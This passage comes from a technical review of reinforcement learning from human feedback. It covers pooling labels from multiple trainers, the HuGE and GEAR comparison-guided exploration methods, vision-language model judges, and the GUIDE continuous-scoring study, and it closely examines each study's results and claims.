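Averaging over many moves reduces this danger. Yamagata and colleagues also give more weight to estimates from states where the trainer has given many labels and the action values are large. The values start at zero, so an agent that has earned no rewards yet has little influence on the estimates. They acknowledge that this rule only works if the values start at or near zero.

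With this method, two trainers never have to comment on the same move, because the agent compares each of them with its own experience. This is a practical advantage over voting, which multiplies the cost by requiring several people to answer the same question.

In tests on the five-by-five version of Pac-Man, the agent received labels from eight simulated trainers with consistencies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Its estimates of all eight consistencies converged on the true values. It learned faster than Q-learning alone and faster than an agent that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer. The agent that assumed 0.8 was in effect counting votes, so a trainer with C = 0.2 tended to cancel out one with C = 0.8, whereas estimating each trainer's consistency makes both useful.

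The agent has to learn its estimates of consistency, however, and Erskine and colleagues found that it did better when it was given the correct value.

The simulated trainers also gave a great deal of feedback. Each commented on one move in five, so together they gave the agent about 1.6 comments per move, and each run lasted 2,000 games.

### Asking only about uncertain moves

Asking only the questions whose answers the agent needs can reduce the crowd's work. In the method of Erskine and colleagues, the agent finishes an episode, ranks its moves by how uncertain it is about them and asks the crowd about the most uncertain ones.

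To measure uncertainty, the agent first estimates the probability p that each move was the best one available. It combines the crowd's earlier labels with its own action values, which it treats as more certain the more often it has tried an action. It then adjusts p for the number of possible actions, N:

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/(N-1)}$$

The uncertainty of the move is the entropy of this adjusted probability:

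$$H = -p'\log_2 p' - (1-p')\log_2(1-p')$$

With four possible actions, an agent with no information gives each a p of 0.25. The adjustment turns this into 0.5, where H has its maximum of 1. At p = 0.5, H is 0.81, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.22. Without the adjustment, H would peak at p = 0.5, so the agent would seem less uncertain when it had no information than when it gave one action a p of 0.5.

Erskine and colleagues tested the method with four simulated trainers whose consistencies were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Besides Pac-Man, the tasks included a taxi game and four versions of the frozen lake. One lake had an open map with many safe routes. The other three were progressively harder, with one or more "gates" that every successful route had to pass through. The agents learned each of these games in 50 runs of 1,000 episodes.

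The last task was to choose insulin doses for three simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Agents trained five times per patient, for 2,000 episodes each time. The table gives the area under the learning curve for the games and, for the patients, the share of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range.

| Task | No feedback | Feedback on random moves | Feedback on the most uncertain moves |
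|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen lake, easiest gated map | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen lake, middle gated map | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen lake, hardest gated map | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Blood glucose, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Blood glucose, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
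| Blood glucose, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. In Pac-Man, feedback on random moves added 85 to the area under the curve, and choosing which moves received feedback added another 29. For the patients, random feedback added between 13 and 24 percentage points, and selection added 5 to 8 more.

Selection mattered most on the hardest lake, where it increased the area by 38 per cent over random feedback. It made almost no difference in the taxi game or on the easiest gated map. Erskine and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poor guide when a task has many good solutions. If two of four moves are equally good, each has a p of about 0.5 however much the agent learns. The entropy stays at 0.81, and the agent can keep requesting feedback on a choice that doesn't matter.

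These results came entirely from simulated trainers, whose answers were based on an agent that had already learned each task, with errors added. That is a reasonable stand-in for people watching Pac-Man, but few non-experts could judge an insulin dose correctly 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Erskine and colleagues plan to collect human feedback in future work.

Human trainers would also have to judge moves from different parts of an episode without watching the game unfold. The Lightning Dodger experiments give some reason for optimism. Lundgard and colleagues expected workers to do worse when the boards appeared out of sequence, but found no significant difference. However, workers can solve each of those boards without knowing what came before, whereas Pac-Man's ghost has a direction of travel that a single still picture may not show.

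### Five advisers in StarCraft

Results with real groups are less encouraging. In *Human Guided Ensemble Learning in StarCraft*, Verstraeten, Jaspers and colleagues had groups of five people advise an agent in a one-on-one fight in the strategy game StarCraft. The agent could shoot from a distance, while its enemy could attack only at close range. Rushing at the enemy ended the fight quickly but was a poor strategy. The best plan was to go down, then right, and shoot from behind some trees.

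Each adviser sat alone and pressed a button to approve of the agent's actions. They gave advice only during the first 5 of 200 episodes, with the game slowed down to give them time. Before starting, they heard which strategies worked well and which didn't.

The agent contained five Q-learners that learned from the same experience, each with a different adviser. Each learner ranked the possible actions, and the agent added up the ranks to choose one. This form of voting gave every adviser equal weight, without estimating who was reliable.

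Approval entered each learner's reward through potential-based shaping. The version that Knox and Stone tried gave a potential to each state, so it couldn't favour one action over another. Here the potential depended on the action too, and the bonus was

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The potential Φ came from a second set of action values, learned by treating each approval as a reward of 10.

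Five of the researchers formed one group of advisers, and the other two groups were new to advising. Each group had one practice run and then nine real ones. Verstraeten and colleagues also tested a single expert adviser and an agent that learned alone.

The agent with one expert learned fastest and needed far fewer steps in the early episodes. With five experts, the agent eventually did slightly better, but it converged at about the same rate as the unadvised agent. The agents advised by the two inexperienced groups never clearly beat the unadvised agent, and one of them took longer to converge than any other group's agent.

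Verstraeten and colleagues blame poor coordination combined with the way the learners generalised. The learners treated horizontal and vertical position as separate features, so approval for going down in one place also made "down" look better in other places that shared one of its coordinates. To correct this, the advisers had to switch from approving "down" to approving "right" at the correct moment. One person could do that easily, but five isolated people switched at different times.

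The slowest group fits this explanation, since its members all gave similar amounts of advice, while in the other two groups one or two people gave most of it. With only three groups, though, this could be a coincidence. The results also varied a lot from run to run, and the correct route was so simple that one expert may have been enough for the agent.

The experiment did not test a single non-expert, so it does not show whether five are better than one. It also did not weight advisers by reliability, although that might not have solved the problem, because every adviser could have been right about the route and still disagreed with the others about when to turn. The multi-trainer version of Advise could have a similar problem because it assumes that each state has one best action. It would treat two people who prefer different but equally good routes as contradicting each other.

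### When trainers make the same mistake

All these ways of pooling work best when different people make different mistakes. The pooled formula overcounts a mistake that several people share, just as Advise overcounts one person's repeated mistake. If five trainers with C = 0.8 approve of a bad move because of the same misunderstanding, the formula puts the odds in the move's favour at 1,024 to 1. With two possible moves, the agent will keep favouring the bad one until its own experience puts the probability that the other is better above 99.9 per cent.

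Voting has the same weakness. Suppose a position is so misleading that each person has only a 30 per cent chance of judging it correctly. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of five people will be right 16 per cent of the time, and a larger crowd will do worse.

The Lightning Dodger results may show this effect. If five people are each right 75 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual votes were right 81 per cent of the time, perhaps because some boards confused many workers at once. The comparison is rough, since Lundgard and colleagues don't say how many answers went into each vote, and some boards may have had more than one safe move.

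A trainer can be right about 90 per cent of moves but consistently wrong about one type of situation. A single reliability estimate, C, for each trainer doesn't show this, so the formula gives their feedback the same weight in every situation. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating reliability separately for different groups of states, but they haven't tried it. Their simulated trainers couldn't have shown the benefit, because each had the same error rate everywhere. Taylor and colleagues warn more generally that nobody yet knows how automated teachers differ from people, or whether a method tuned on one will suit the other.

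Shared mistakes are most dangerous when the agent has no task reward to check them against. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study this problem with trainers who compare two attempts and choose the better one. Their method learns a reward R for each attempt and a trust value α for each trainer. The probability that trainer k prefers attempt i to attempt j is

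$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\,[R(i)-R(j)]}}$$

A positive α means the trainer tends to prefer attempts with a higher reward. An α near zero means the answers are mostly noise. A negative α means the trainer tends to choose the worse attempt, so the method reverses their answers.

If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the predicted answers stay the same because the two minus signs cancel. The comparisons alone therefore can't show which version is true, and an agent that learns the wrong one will pursue the opposite of the intended goal. To choose between them, Hosseini and colleagues have to assume that most trainers are reliable. In simulations where that was true, the method chose the correct version about 99 per cent of the time. If most trainers shared the same reversed idea of the goal, the method could learn that idea and reverse the answers of the few who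 were right.

The agent can use task rewards to judge which trainers are reliable. In the method of Yamagata and colleagues, a trainer who keeps praising losing moves will eventually get a low reliability estimate, C, even if all the other trainers agree with them. But the agent needs rewards to learn which moves lose, and it has received very few early in training, when advice could save it the most time.

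## Human Guided Exploration: comparisons from 109 online annotators

The pooling methods in the last section try to work out which trainers to believe. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) instead limits what a wrong answer can affect. As Torne, Balsells and colleagues explain in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), a reward normally both defines success and guides the agent towards it. HuGE uses people's answers only to guide where the agent explores, never as a reward.

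The method suits tasks in which success means reaching a particular state, such as a kitchen with a certain cabinet open. The agent is given the goal state but receives no reward on the way there.

### From comparisons to a place to explore

An annotator sees two states that the agent has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network learns from these answers to estimate d(s,g), the distance from state s to goal g, where a smaller number always means closer. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for paired comparisons to which Hosseini and colleagues added trust values:

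$$P(s_1 \text{ preferred to } s_2) = \frac{e^{-d(s_1,g)}}{e^{-d(s_1,g)} + e^{-d(s_2,g)}}$$

Training adjusts the distances to make the annotators' actual answers as probable as possible. If one state has a distance of 1 and another has a distance of 3, the model expects people to prefer the first 88 per cent of the time. (*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* prints this formula with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own formula for choosing states. The version here matches the one in the follow-up paper.)

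The agent then chooses a state to return to, which Torne and colleagues call a breadcrumb. It picks from the states it has already reached, with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(b,g)}}{\sum_{s} e^{-\alpha\, d(s,g)}}$$

where α sets how far the agent trusts the estimate. With three states at distances of 1, 2 and 3 and an α of 1, the agent picks them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. With an α of 3 it picks the closest 95 per cent of the time, and with an α of 0 it ignores the annotators and picks each equally often.

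The whole loop runs as follows:

1. The agent picks a breadcrumb.
2. Starting from the usual starting point, it follows its current policy towards the breadcrumb until it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. It makes random moves from there for a fixed number of steps, which may take it somewhere new.
4. It stores the route and trains its policy on everything stored so far.
5. From time to time it asks for more comparisons and retrains the distance estimate. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, it carries on with the old one.

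### Learning from failed attempts

The agent has no reward to learn from, so in step 4 HuGE uses goal relabelling, which treats a route that missed its intended goal as an example of how to reach the place where it ended. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues introduced this form of relabelling in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019).

On the five-by-five grid, suppose the agent aims for the top right corner, moves right, right, up and up, and stops in the centre. It missed the corner, but its moves correctly show how to reach the centre. Each square it passed through on the way can also serve as a goal, so the four moves give ten examples, each consisting of a state, a later state and the move the agent made from the first state. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy, without a critic, to reproduce the recorded move given the current state and a goal.

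This step does not use the annotators' answers, so if those answers lead the agent to a useless corner, it still learns a correct route there.

Relabelling also has a weakness, because it treats every move before arrival as a good one. If the agent had gone right, left and right again on its way to the centre, it would have learned that going left leads there. HuGE reduces the problem by dropping redundant states from the stored routes. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) makes the related criticism that plain relabelling ignores what the moves failed to achieve, and it adds negative feedback from the original goal.

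Relabelling also doesn't lead the agent anywhere new. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent that used it alone learned to reach a few nearby rooms, then walked into a wall when told to go to the room on the other side. An agent that sought out the least visited places found that room, but only after exploring all the others. HuGE's comparisons are meant to avoid both outcomes.

### Six simulated tasks

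Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE with a simulated teacher, which compared states using a hand-written distance formula for each task. Two tasks involved finding a way through rooms or a maze. In the others, a robot arm had to push a puck around walls, open three things in a kitchen in the right order, stack three blocks, or build a small castle (Bandu). The table gives the distance from the goal after training, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own units, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

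| Task | Relabelling alone | Comparisons used as a reward | Hand-written formula used as a reward | HuGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Maze | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Puck | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Kitchen | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 0.67 |
| Block stacking | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Bandu | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 0.36 |

HuGE came closest in every task except the maze, where the hand-written reward did better. We can't calculate a speed-up for many of the other results because the competing method never reached the goal.

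The second and last columns differ in both how the agents used people's comparisons and how they learned, so comparing them doesn't directly test HuGE's central idea. The agents that treated comparisons as a reward learned with PPO, a standard method that improves the policy by trial and error, while HuGE learned by relabelling. Some of HuGE's lead may come from the learning method rather than from keeping people's answers out of the reward.

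### The crowd in the kitchen

In the main human experiment, 109 people trained the simulated kitchen robot through a web page. Torne and colleagues first showed them a video of a successful attempt. The annotators then judged which of two pictures was closer to having the sliding cabinet, the microwave and the hinged cabinet all open, or clicked "I don't know".

The annotators lived in 13 countries and took part whenever they liked. They were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators rather than anonymous workers from an online marketplace. Nearly half were aged 18 to 24, and 39 per cent had a graduate or professional degree. Torne and colleagues call them non-experts but don't report how many knew anything about robotics.

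The recommended 30 comparisons took less than two minutes on average, and annotators could stop early. They provided 2,678 labels in total, about 25 each.

The agent learned better from the crowd than from the simulated teacher. Torne and colleagues suggest people noticed things the teacher's simple formula left out. In the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues, volunteers also beat a simulated teacher because they had a broader idea of good play.

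The agent trained on the crowd's labels also did better than one trained on 1,670 labels from four people. The crowd gave 60 per cent more labels in total, but both agents requested 20 labels after every 50 attempts, so they should have had a similar number at the same stage of training. Torne and colleagues conclude only that a wider variety of annotators did no harm, which seems right because a single comparison on one task can't show that variety helps.

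### Two robot runs

HuGE also trained a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, on two tasks. The robot learned to pick up socks and put them in place with about 130 labels over 20 hours (about 30 hours according to an appendix), and to draw the letter U with 150 labels over 6 hours.

MIT EECS's news article *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* reports that data from the 109 people trained these robots. According to the paper, however, one annotator labeled each run, and the crowd worked only on the simulated kitchen.

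The robot also started with five imperfect demonstrations of each task, which Torne and colleagues used to train both the policy and the distance estimate. Later states in a demonstration are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones, so a demonstration of n steps provides n(n+1)/2 comparisons without any annotator. If each drawing demonstration filled its 12-step episode, the five provided 390 comparisons, more than twice as many as the annotator did.

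The robot experiments included no comparison run without human labels, so they show that the method is practical on real hardware but don't measure a speed-up. The drawings had no automatic measure of success, so two people scored them out of ten.

### Trading labels for training steps

How often to ask for comparisons depends on whether labels or training steps are scarcer. In the four-room task, with a simulated teacher, Torne and colleagues tried asking after every attempt, or every 15, 100 or 500 attempts. Asking more often reduced the number of steps the agent needed to succeed but increased the number of labels. They suggest saving labels in simulation, where steps are easy to collect, and saving steps on a real robot, where each attempt takes time.

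The number of labels per request mattered less. Five at a time worked about as well as 20 or 100, though one at a time was much worse.

The learned distance estimate also saves labels, because it applies to states that nobody has compared. Torne and colleagues tested HuGE against a method in which the teacher picks the most promising state for the agent to return to. HuGE needed 40 per cent fewer labels when the questions came every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59 per cent fewer when they came every 500. At that lowest frequency, three of the four runs without a learned estimate failed.

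### Does wrong feedback only slow learning?

Torne and colleagues make the strong claim that when exploration is separated from learning, wrong or missing feedback harms exploration but the policy is "still convergent to the optimal solution".

Their noise test partly supports this. In the four-room task, they added random errors to the distances the simulated teacher used to compare two states. The start was about 1.6 units from the goal, and the centres of neighbouring rooms were about 0.5 units apart. With noise of 1, the agent still learned to reach the goal but needed more steps. If 1 is the standard deviation of an independent error on each distance, the teacher would have chosen wrongly about 36 per cent of the time when comparing states one room apart.

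The resulting distance estimate had three low points, only one of them at the goal. An agent that used the estimate as its reward could have settled at a wrong one, whereas HuGE learned to reach all three. *SENIOR* (2025), which learns a reward from comparisons, reports that performance fell seriously on two robot tasks when 10 per cent of answers were wrong. The tasks and learners differ, so the contrast with HuGE is only suggestive.

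But random errors are easier for HuGE to handle than other errors. With an α of 1 and two states to choose between, the formulas for the annotator's preference and the agent's choice are identical, so the agent visits each state about as often as people prefer it. If 36 per cent of the answers are wrong, it goes to the better state 64 per cent of the time. If everyone guesses, it goes there half the time, as it would with no advice.

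If nine in ten people make the same mistake, the agent visits the better state only 10 per cent of the time, which is worse than with no advice. With an α of 3, it goes there about once in 730 attempts. If everyone is wrong, no finite distance fits the answers, so further training keeps pushing the probability of visiting the better state towards zero.

The four-room task shows how such a mistake could arise. The agent starts in the bottom right room and must reach a goal in the room directly above, but the only route is through the two rooms on the left. Someone who judges by straight-line distance would prefer states against the dividing wall to states in the next room along the route. The simulated teacher never made this mistake, because its errors were random. Torne and colleagues also tested a teacher that couldn't tell similar states apart and one that stopped answering partway through.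 Both slowed learning without preventing it, but neither was consistently wrong.

An agent that learns slowly can also fail when training time is limited. Torne and colleagues note that noisy labels make HuGE more like undirected exploration. In the four-room task, their undirected agent finished at an average distance of 0.13 from the goal, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs. Success required getting within 0.05.

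The claim about reaching the best policy needs further conditions. Ghosh and colleagues proved that relabelling finds the best policy if each action always has the same result and the data cover every action in every state. HuGE's random moves may eventually provide that coverage, but misleading advice can delay it greatly. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee is also loose for long tasks. If the learned policy's action probabilities are within ε of the ideal ones, its chance of success over T steps can fall short of the best by as much as εT. For the 50-step four-room task, an error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 50 percentage points.

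When actions have uncertain results, an agent trained by relabelling can learn a suboptimal policy even from complete data. Suppose that action A reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time and action B reaches it 50 per cent of the time, and the agent has tried each equally often. Of the attempts that reached the goal, 64 per cent began with A and 36 per cent with B. An agent that copies those proportions succeeds 76 per cent of the time, while one that always chooses A succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

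More practice doesn't necessarily correct this, because the data also include attempts aimed at other goals. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proved that these methods can fail to reach the best policy in a wide class of such environments. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result is close to the best possible when the environment is close enough to deterministic. This is more reassuring for robots, whose actions usually have fairly predictable effects, but the proofs cover environments with a finite number of states and don't account for the errors of neural networks.

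HuGE keeps the agent from adopting an annotator's mistake as its goal, but the mistake can still slow the agent down. The delay depends on how many annotators make the same mistake and how much weight the agent gives their advice.

### Training without manual resets

HuGE starts every attempt from the same place, so on a real robot a person or mechanism has to put everything back each time. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) remove most of that work with GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement Learning). The agent alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to get back to the start, and comparisons guide it in both directions.

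Without resets, the agent may be unable to get from where it is now to a state it once reached from the start. For example, a robot that has pushed a bowl into a corner may not yet know how to get it out, so aiming for a state with the bowl in the middle of the table is useless. In HuGE this would affect only one attempt, but here the robot could stay stuck.

GEAR therefore filters the candidates before using the distance estimate. It learns how often the stored routes lead from one state to another, uses this to score each candidate from the current state, and drops any that score below a threshold. If none are left, the agent moves at random. GEAR also chooses a new target every five steps, while HuGE chooses one per attempt.

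With a simulated teacher and no resets, GEAR learned all four simulated tasks and clearly outperformed HuGE, which often got trapped trying to reach impossible targets. But the threshold needs careful tuning. In one navigation task, a value of 5 worked better than 1, 10 or 20.

Balsells and colleagues then compared four sources of human labels in the four-room task:

| Source | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
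| Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Experts, mostly in computer science or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One novice, an acquaintance of the researchers | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the algorithm | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned successfully from all four, and Balsells and colleagues found no loss of performance with non-experts. One novice was enough to train the agent, which the StarCraft study could not show because it had no single non-expert to compare with its groups. But this result comes from one person and a simple navigation task, where most people can see which of two positions is nearer the goal.

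The Mechanical Turk workers were also a selected group. Each held the site's qualification for reliable workers and answered eight real questions and four test questions with known answers. Balsells and colleagues excluded 12 of the original 78 people for failing their requirements. They treated everyone who passed as equally trustworthy, whereas other methods estimate each trainer's reliability.

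Marketplace workers trained real robots with GEAR. A wheeled TurtleBot learned to cross a furnished room using 453 labels from 40 people over eight hours, and a Franka robot arm learned to push an object across a table using 200 labels from 22 people in one hour. Both began with about ten demonstrations. The arm also needed a manual reset about once every half hour, when a person nudged the object out of a corner.

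### Other judges, and a return to rewards

HuGE and GEAR choose targets only from states the agent has already reached. In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) let a high-level policy propose new targets and reward it based on human comparisons. They warn that people may prefer targets close to the final goal, which an agent early in training can't reach yet. *MENTOR* therefore limits how far away a target can be and adjusts the limit as the agent improves.

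The more recent *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) replaces the annotators with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model trained on both images and text. The model looks at pictures of two states and judges which is closer to a written goal, such as "open the drawer". It makes mistakes, so each promising state gets a rating like a chess player's, which changes only a little after each comparison. This limits the effect of one wrong answer. The chess rating formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry.

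Unlike HuGE, *GoalLadder* then turns the result into a reward that increases as the agent gets closer to the top-rated state, so a persistent error in the ratings would give the agent the wrong goal. *GoalLadder* averaged about 95 per cent success across seven simulated tasks, compared with about 45 per cent for the best rival method that used such models. Its robot tasks required ten comparisons every 500 steps. Over 100,000 steps that is 2,000 comparisons, about three-quarters of the number HuGE's whole crowd provided, which makes an automatic judge appealing.

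*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also has a model compare pictures, including some of a simulated kitchen. If the goal object looks the same in both pictures, the model must prefer the one in which the robot's gripper is closer to it. The method uses the answers for potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing which policies are best. This is another way to keep a judge's mistakes from changing what counts as success, but unlike HuGE, it needs a task reward to define success.

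## GUIDE: continuous scoring by 50 untrained people

Unlike HuGE, which keeps human feedback out of the reward, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds it directly. Trainers scored an agent continuously while it learned. A second network learned to imitate each trainer so that training could continue after the person left.

### From a mouse position to a reward

The trainer watches the agent and hovers a mouse over a window on the screen. The cursor's position sets a score between −1 and 1. The system records about two scores a second, or roughly 1,200 in ten minutes.

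TAMER spreads each key press over several recent moves, but GUIDE shifts all the scores back by a fixed delay of 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games. The researchers chose these delays by trying the system themselves. If a participant reacts half a second more slowly than the researchers did, GUIDE assigns each score to a moment half a second too late.

The shifted score f is then added to the task reward:

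$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + f_t$$

This is reward shaping without the potential-based guarantee, but the maze games have some protection against endless loops. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching its target, so it earns nothing by wandering, even with constant top scores. Praise can still cancel most of the penalty for being slow. At GUIDE's discount of 0.99, arriving ten steps late normally lowers the agent's return by more than 10 points, but only by about 1 if the trainer gives full marks throughout the delay.

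The agent learns from the combined reward using DDPG, a standard method that trains a critic and a policy network together. The critic estimates future scores as well as future task rewards.

### Results in three games

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithms, paid them $20 each and asked them only to judge how well the agent was doing. According to the GUIDE paper, people scored the agent for 10 minutes per game, and a model that imitated their scoring then took over for another 10. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which reused the data, reports 5 minutes of human scoring for bowling.

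The games ran on CREW, a platform for experiments with people and AI agents. Participants can score an agent, take control of it or play the game themselves, while the platform records data such as eye movements and brain activity (Zhang, Ji and Chen, *CREW*, 2024). It can run several sessions at once, which allowed the team to test 50 people within a week.

In bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball, when to steer it and in which direction. In Find Treasure, it had 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze it could see only as it explored. Hide-and-seek had the same time limit, but the target was a second player that followed fixed rules and ran away.

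Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG alone, SAC (another standard method), and a version of Deep TAMER that they had adapted to continuous actions. In the maze games, they also gave a DDPG agent an engineered reward for exploring until it saw the target and then for getting closer.

- **Bowling:** All the methods performed about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. Each test was a single game of ten rolls, so small differences mean little.
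- **Find Treasure:** GUIDE did much better than DDPG and continuous Deep TAMER. It came closest to the engineered reward when its trainers had done well on a set of cognitive tests.
- **Hide-and-seek:** GUIDE again clearly beat both. In a separate report on continuous Deep TAMER, Zhang and colleagues found that it did no better here than ordinary reinforcement learning, although it learned faster in Find Treasure.

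The gap between GUIDE and continuous Deep TAMER doesn't show that a sliding score is better than "good" or "bad", because Deep TAMER also ignores the task reward and future approval and handles delay differently. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of feedback more directly by collecting them from two groups of crowd workers on a robot task. People who gave scores on a scale were less consistent when they judged the same behaviour again, but their scores could still help learning if the method handled them properly.

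Part of GUIDE's advantage probably came from better exploration. In Find Treasure, agents with human trainers uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents after two minutes of scoring. By the end of training, the DDPG agents explored about as well. This comparison used the 15 trainers with the best cognitive test scores, so it may overstate the benefit of an average trainer.

### What "up to 30%" means

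The paper's headline result is that GUIDE increased the success rate by "up to 30%" over "its RL baseline", DDPG. This is the largest gap between the two that Zhang and colleagues report in the maze games. The success rate is the share of 100 test episodes in which the agent reached its target in time.

The 30 per cent is probably a difference in percentage points, since the paper gives another gap in success rate as "points", but it doesn't say so. If DDPG succeeded 40 per cent of the time, a gain of 30 points would bring the rate to 70 per cent, while a relative gain of 30 per cent would bring it to 52. For the average of all 50 trainers, the paper says only that GUIDE beat DDPG by a large margin.

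*Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (Pratt School of Engineering, 2024), a news article from the researchers' university, mistakenly describes the 30 per cent as a gain over other human-guided methods. The paper gives 50 per cent for the gap with continuous Deep TAMER.

Neither figure measures learning speed. Zhang and colleagues also report that GUIDE reached the level of the unadvised agents in half the training time, which makes it about twice as fast by time to threshold. This time includes the minutes people spent scoring, which many studies leave out. But the comparison lasts only 20 minutes, too short to show whether the unadvised agents would have caught up.

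### Six cognitive tests

Before training the agents, participants took six short tests, each with six trials. The table shows which tests predicted success with continuous Deep TAMER in the CREW study.

| Test | What the person does | Game in which better scorers trained better agents |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball with a target on the other side of the screen | No significant link reported |
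| Reflex | Clicks as soon as the screen turns green | Hide-and-seek |
| Theory of behaviour | Predicts where a moving ball will be one second later | Find Treasure |
| Mental rotation | Picks the one shape of three that can't be rotated to match another | Find Treasure |
| Mental fitting | Picks the one shape of three that fits another | Find Treasure |
| Spatial mapping | Watches an agent cross a maze, then picks that maze from three | Left out, because nearly everyone did equally well |

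The results with GUIDE were similar. People with higher overall rankings on the tests trained better agents (p = 0.001), and mental rotation and mental fitting were the best predictors. The strength of the link is unknown, because the paper gives a correlation coefficient of 7.522 and such coefficients can't exceed 1.

Some of these links are probably real, but others could be chance, and it's hard to know which. Five usable tests and three games make 15 pairs, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold we'd expect about one false positive. The CREW paper reports four significant pairs, although its chart caption seems to contradict the hide-and-seek result. Each person also trained only one agent per game, so a good result could reflect a lucky run as well as a good trainer.

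Even a real correlation wouldn't show that these abilities make someone a better trainer, because motivation or video game experience might improve both test scores and training. Zhang and colleagues say they "do not draw a general conclusion" from the CREW results, whereas the Pratt School of Engineering says the abilities "significantly influenced" how well people trained agents.

The reflex result may also depend on how the system handles delay. If the system attaches a slow trainer's scores to the wrong moves, the trainer will look bad despite having good judgement. Measuring each person's delay before training might reduce this disadvantage, but neither study tried it.

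### What the imitated trainer preserves

While the person scores the agent, a second network learns to predict the score from the state and the action. The researchers set aside one attempt in five to check its predictions, so they could stop training before the network memorised the scores. When the person leaves, the predictions replace the human scores in the reward.

Knox and Stone gradually reduced the influence of their human model, but GUIDE's formula keeps the imitated score at full strength. Any mistake the network has learned therefore continues to affect the reward. Random scoring errors should mostly average out, but if the trainer always approves of staying close to the walls, or always reacts late, the network will learn to score the same way.

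The network also can't adjust to a trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves. Suppose a trainer gives wandering a score of 0.8 at first, when any movement is welcome, and −0.4 later, when the trainer expects more. The network learns from both scores, so it will predict a score near their average, 0.2, and wandering will still earn a mildly positive score after the trainer has come to disapprove of it.

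Ji and Chen found signs of this problem in GUIDE's data. The same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical clips from different times, especially in the maze games. They think people's standards changed, which would fit MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog. But inattention could produce the same pattern.

They solve this by comparing scores only if the trainer gave them within about five seconds of each other. Ten consecutive scores make 45 pairs, and the clip with the higher score in each pair counts as the better one. If the scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. A network then learns a reward from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example, it would learn that wandering was better than standing still early on and worse than heading for the treasure later, and these two judgements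 don't conflict.

This method beat GUIDE's imitated trainer in all three games when it used data from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, but it fell slightly behind in Find Treasure when it used data from all 50. Ji and Chen then had the 50 people's reward networks vote on each pair of clips and trained new networks on the vote shares. This version did best in every game, and in the maze games it beat the engineered reward, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit.

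However, each agent now depended on scores from 50 people, or 500 minutes of human work per maze game.

It's also unclear how much the imitated trainer contributed to GUIDE's original results. Zhang and colleagues show examples of the network giving sensible scores to attempts it hadn't seen, but didn't test what happens if the person leaves and no imitated trainer takes over.

### Volunteered and requested feedback

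GUIDE requires a score at every moment, even when the trainer has no opinion. Another option is to get feedback only in the states where it is most needed. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes a 2016 algorithm in which the person and the agent jointly identify those states.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people should volunteer feedback or wait for a request. Participants wearing virtual reality headsets sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop while a robot delivered and removed the crates. They could press thumbs up or thumbs down to say whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group of 23 people gave feedback whenever they wanted, while the system asked the other 21 for feedback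 after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

| | Volunteered | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Average responses per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
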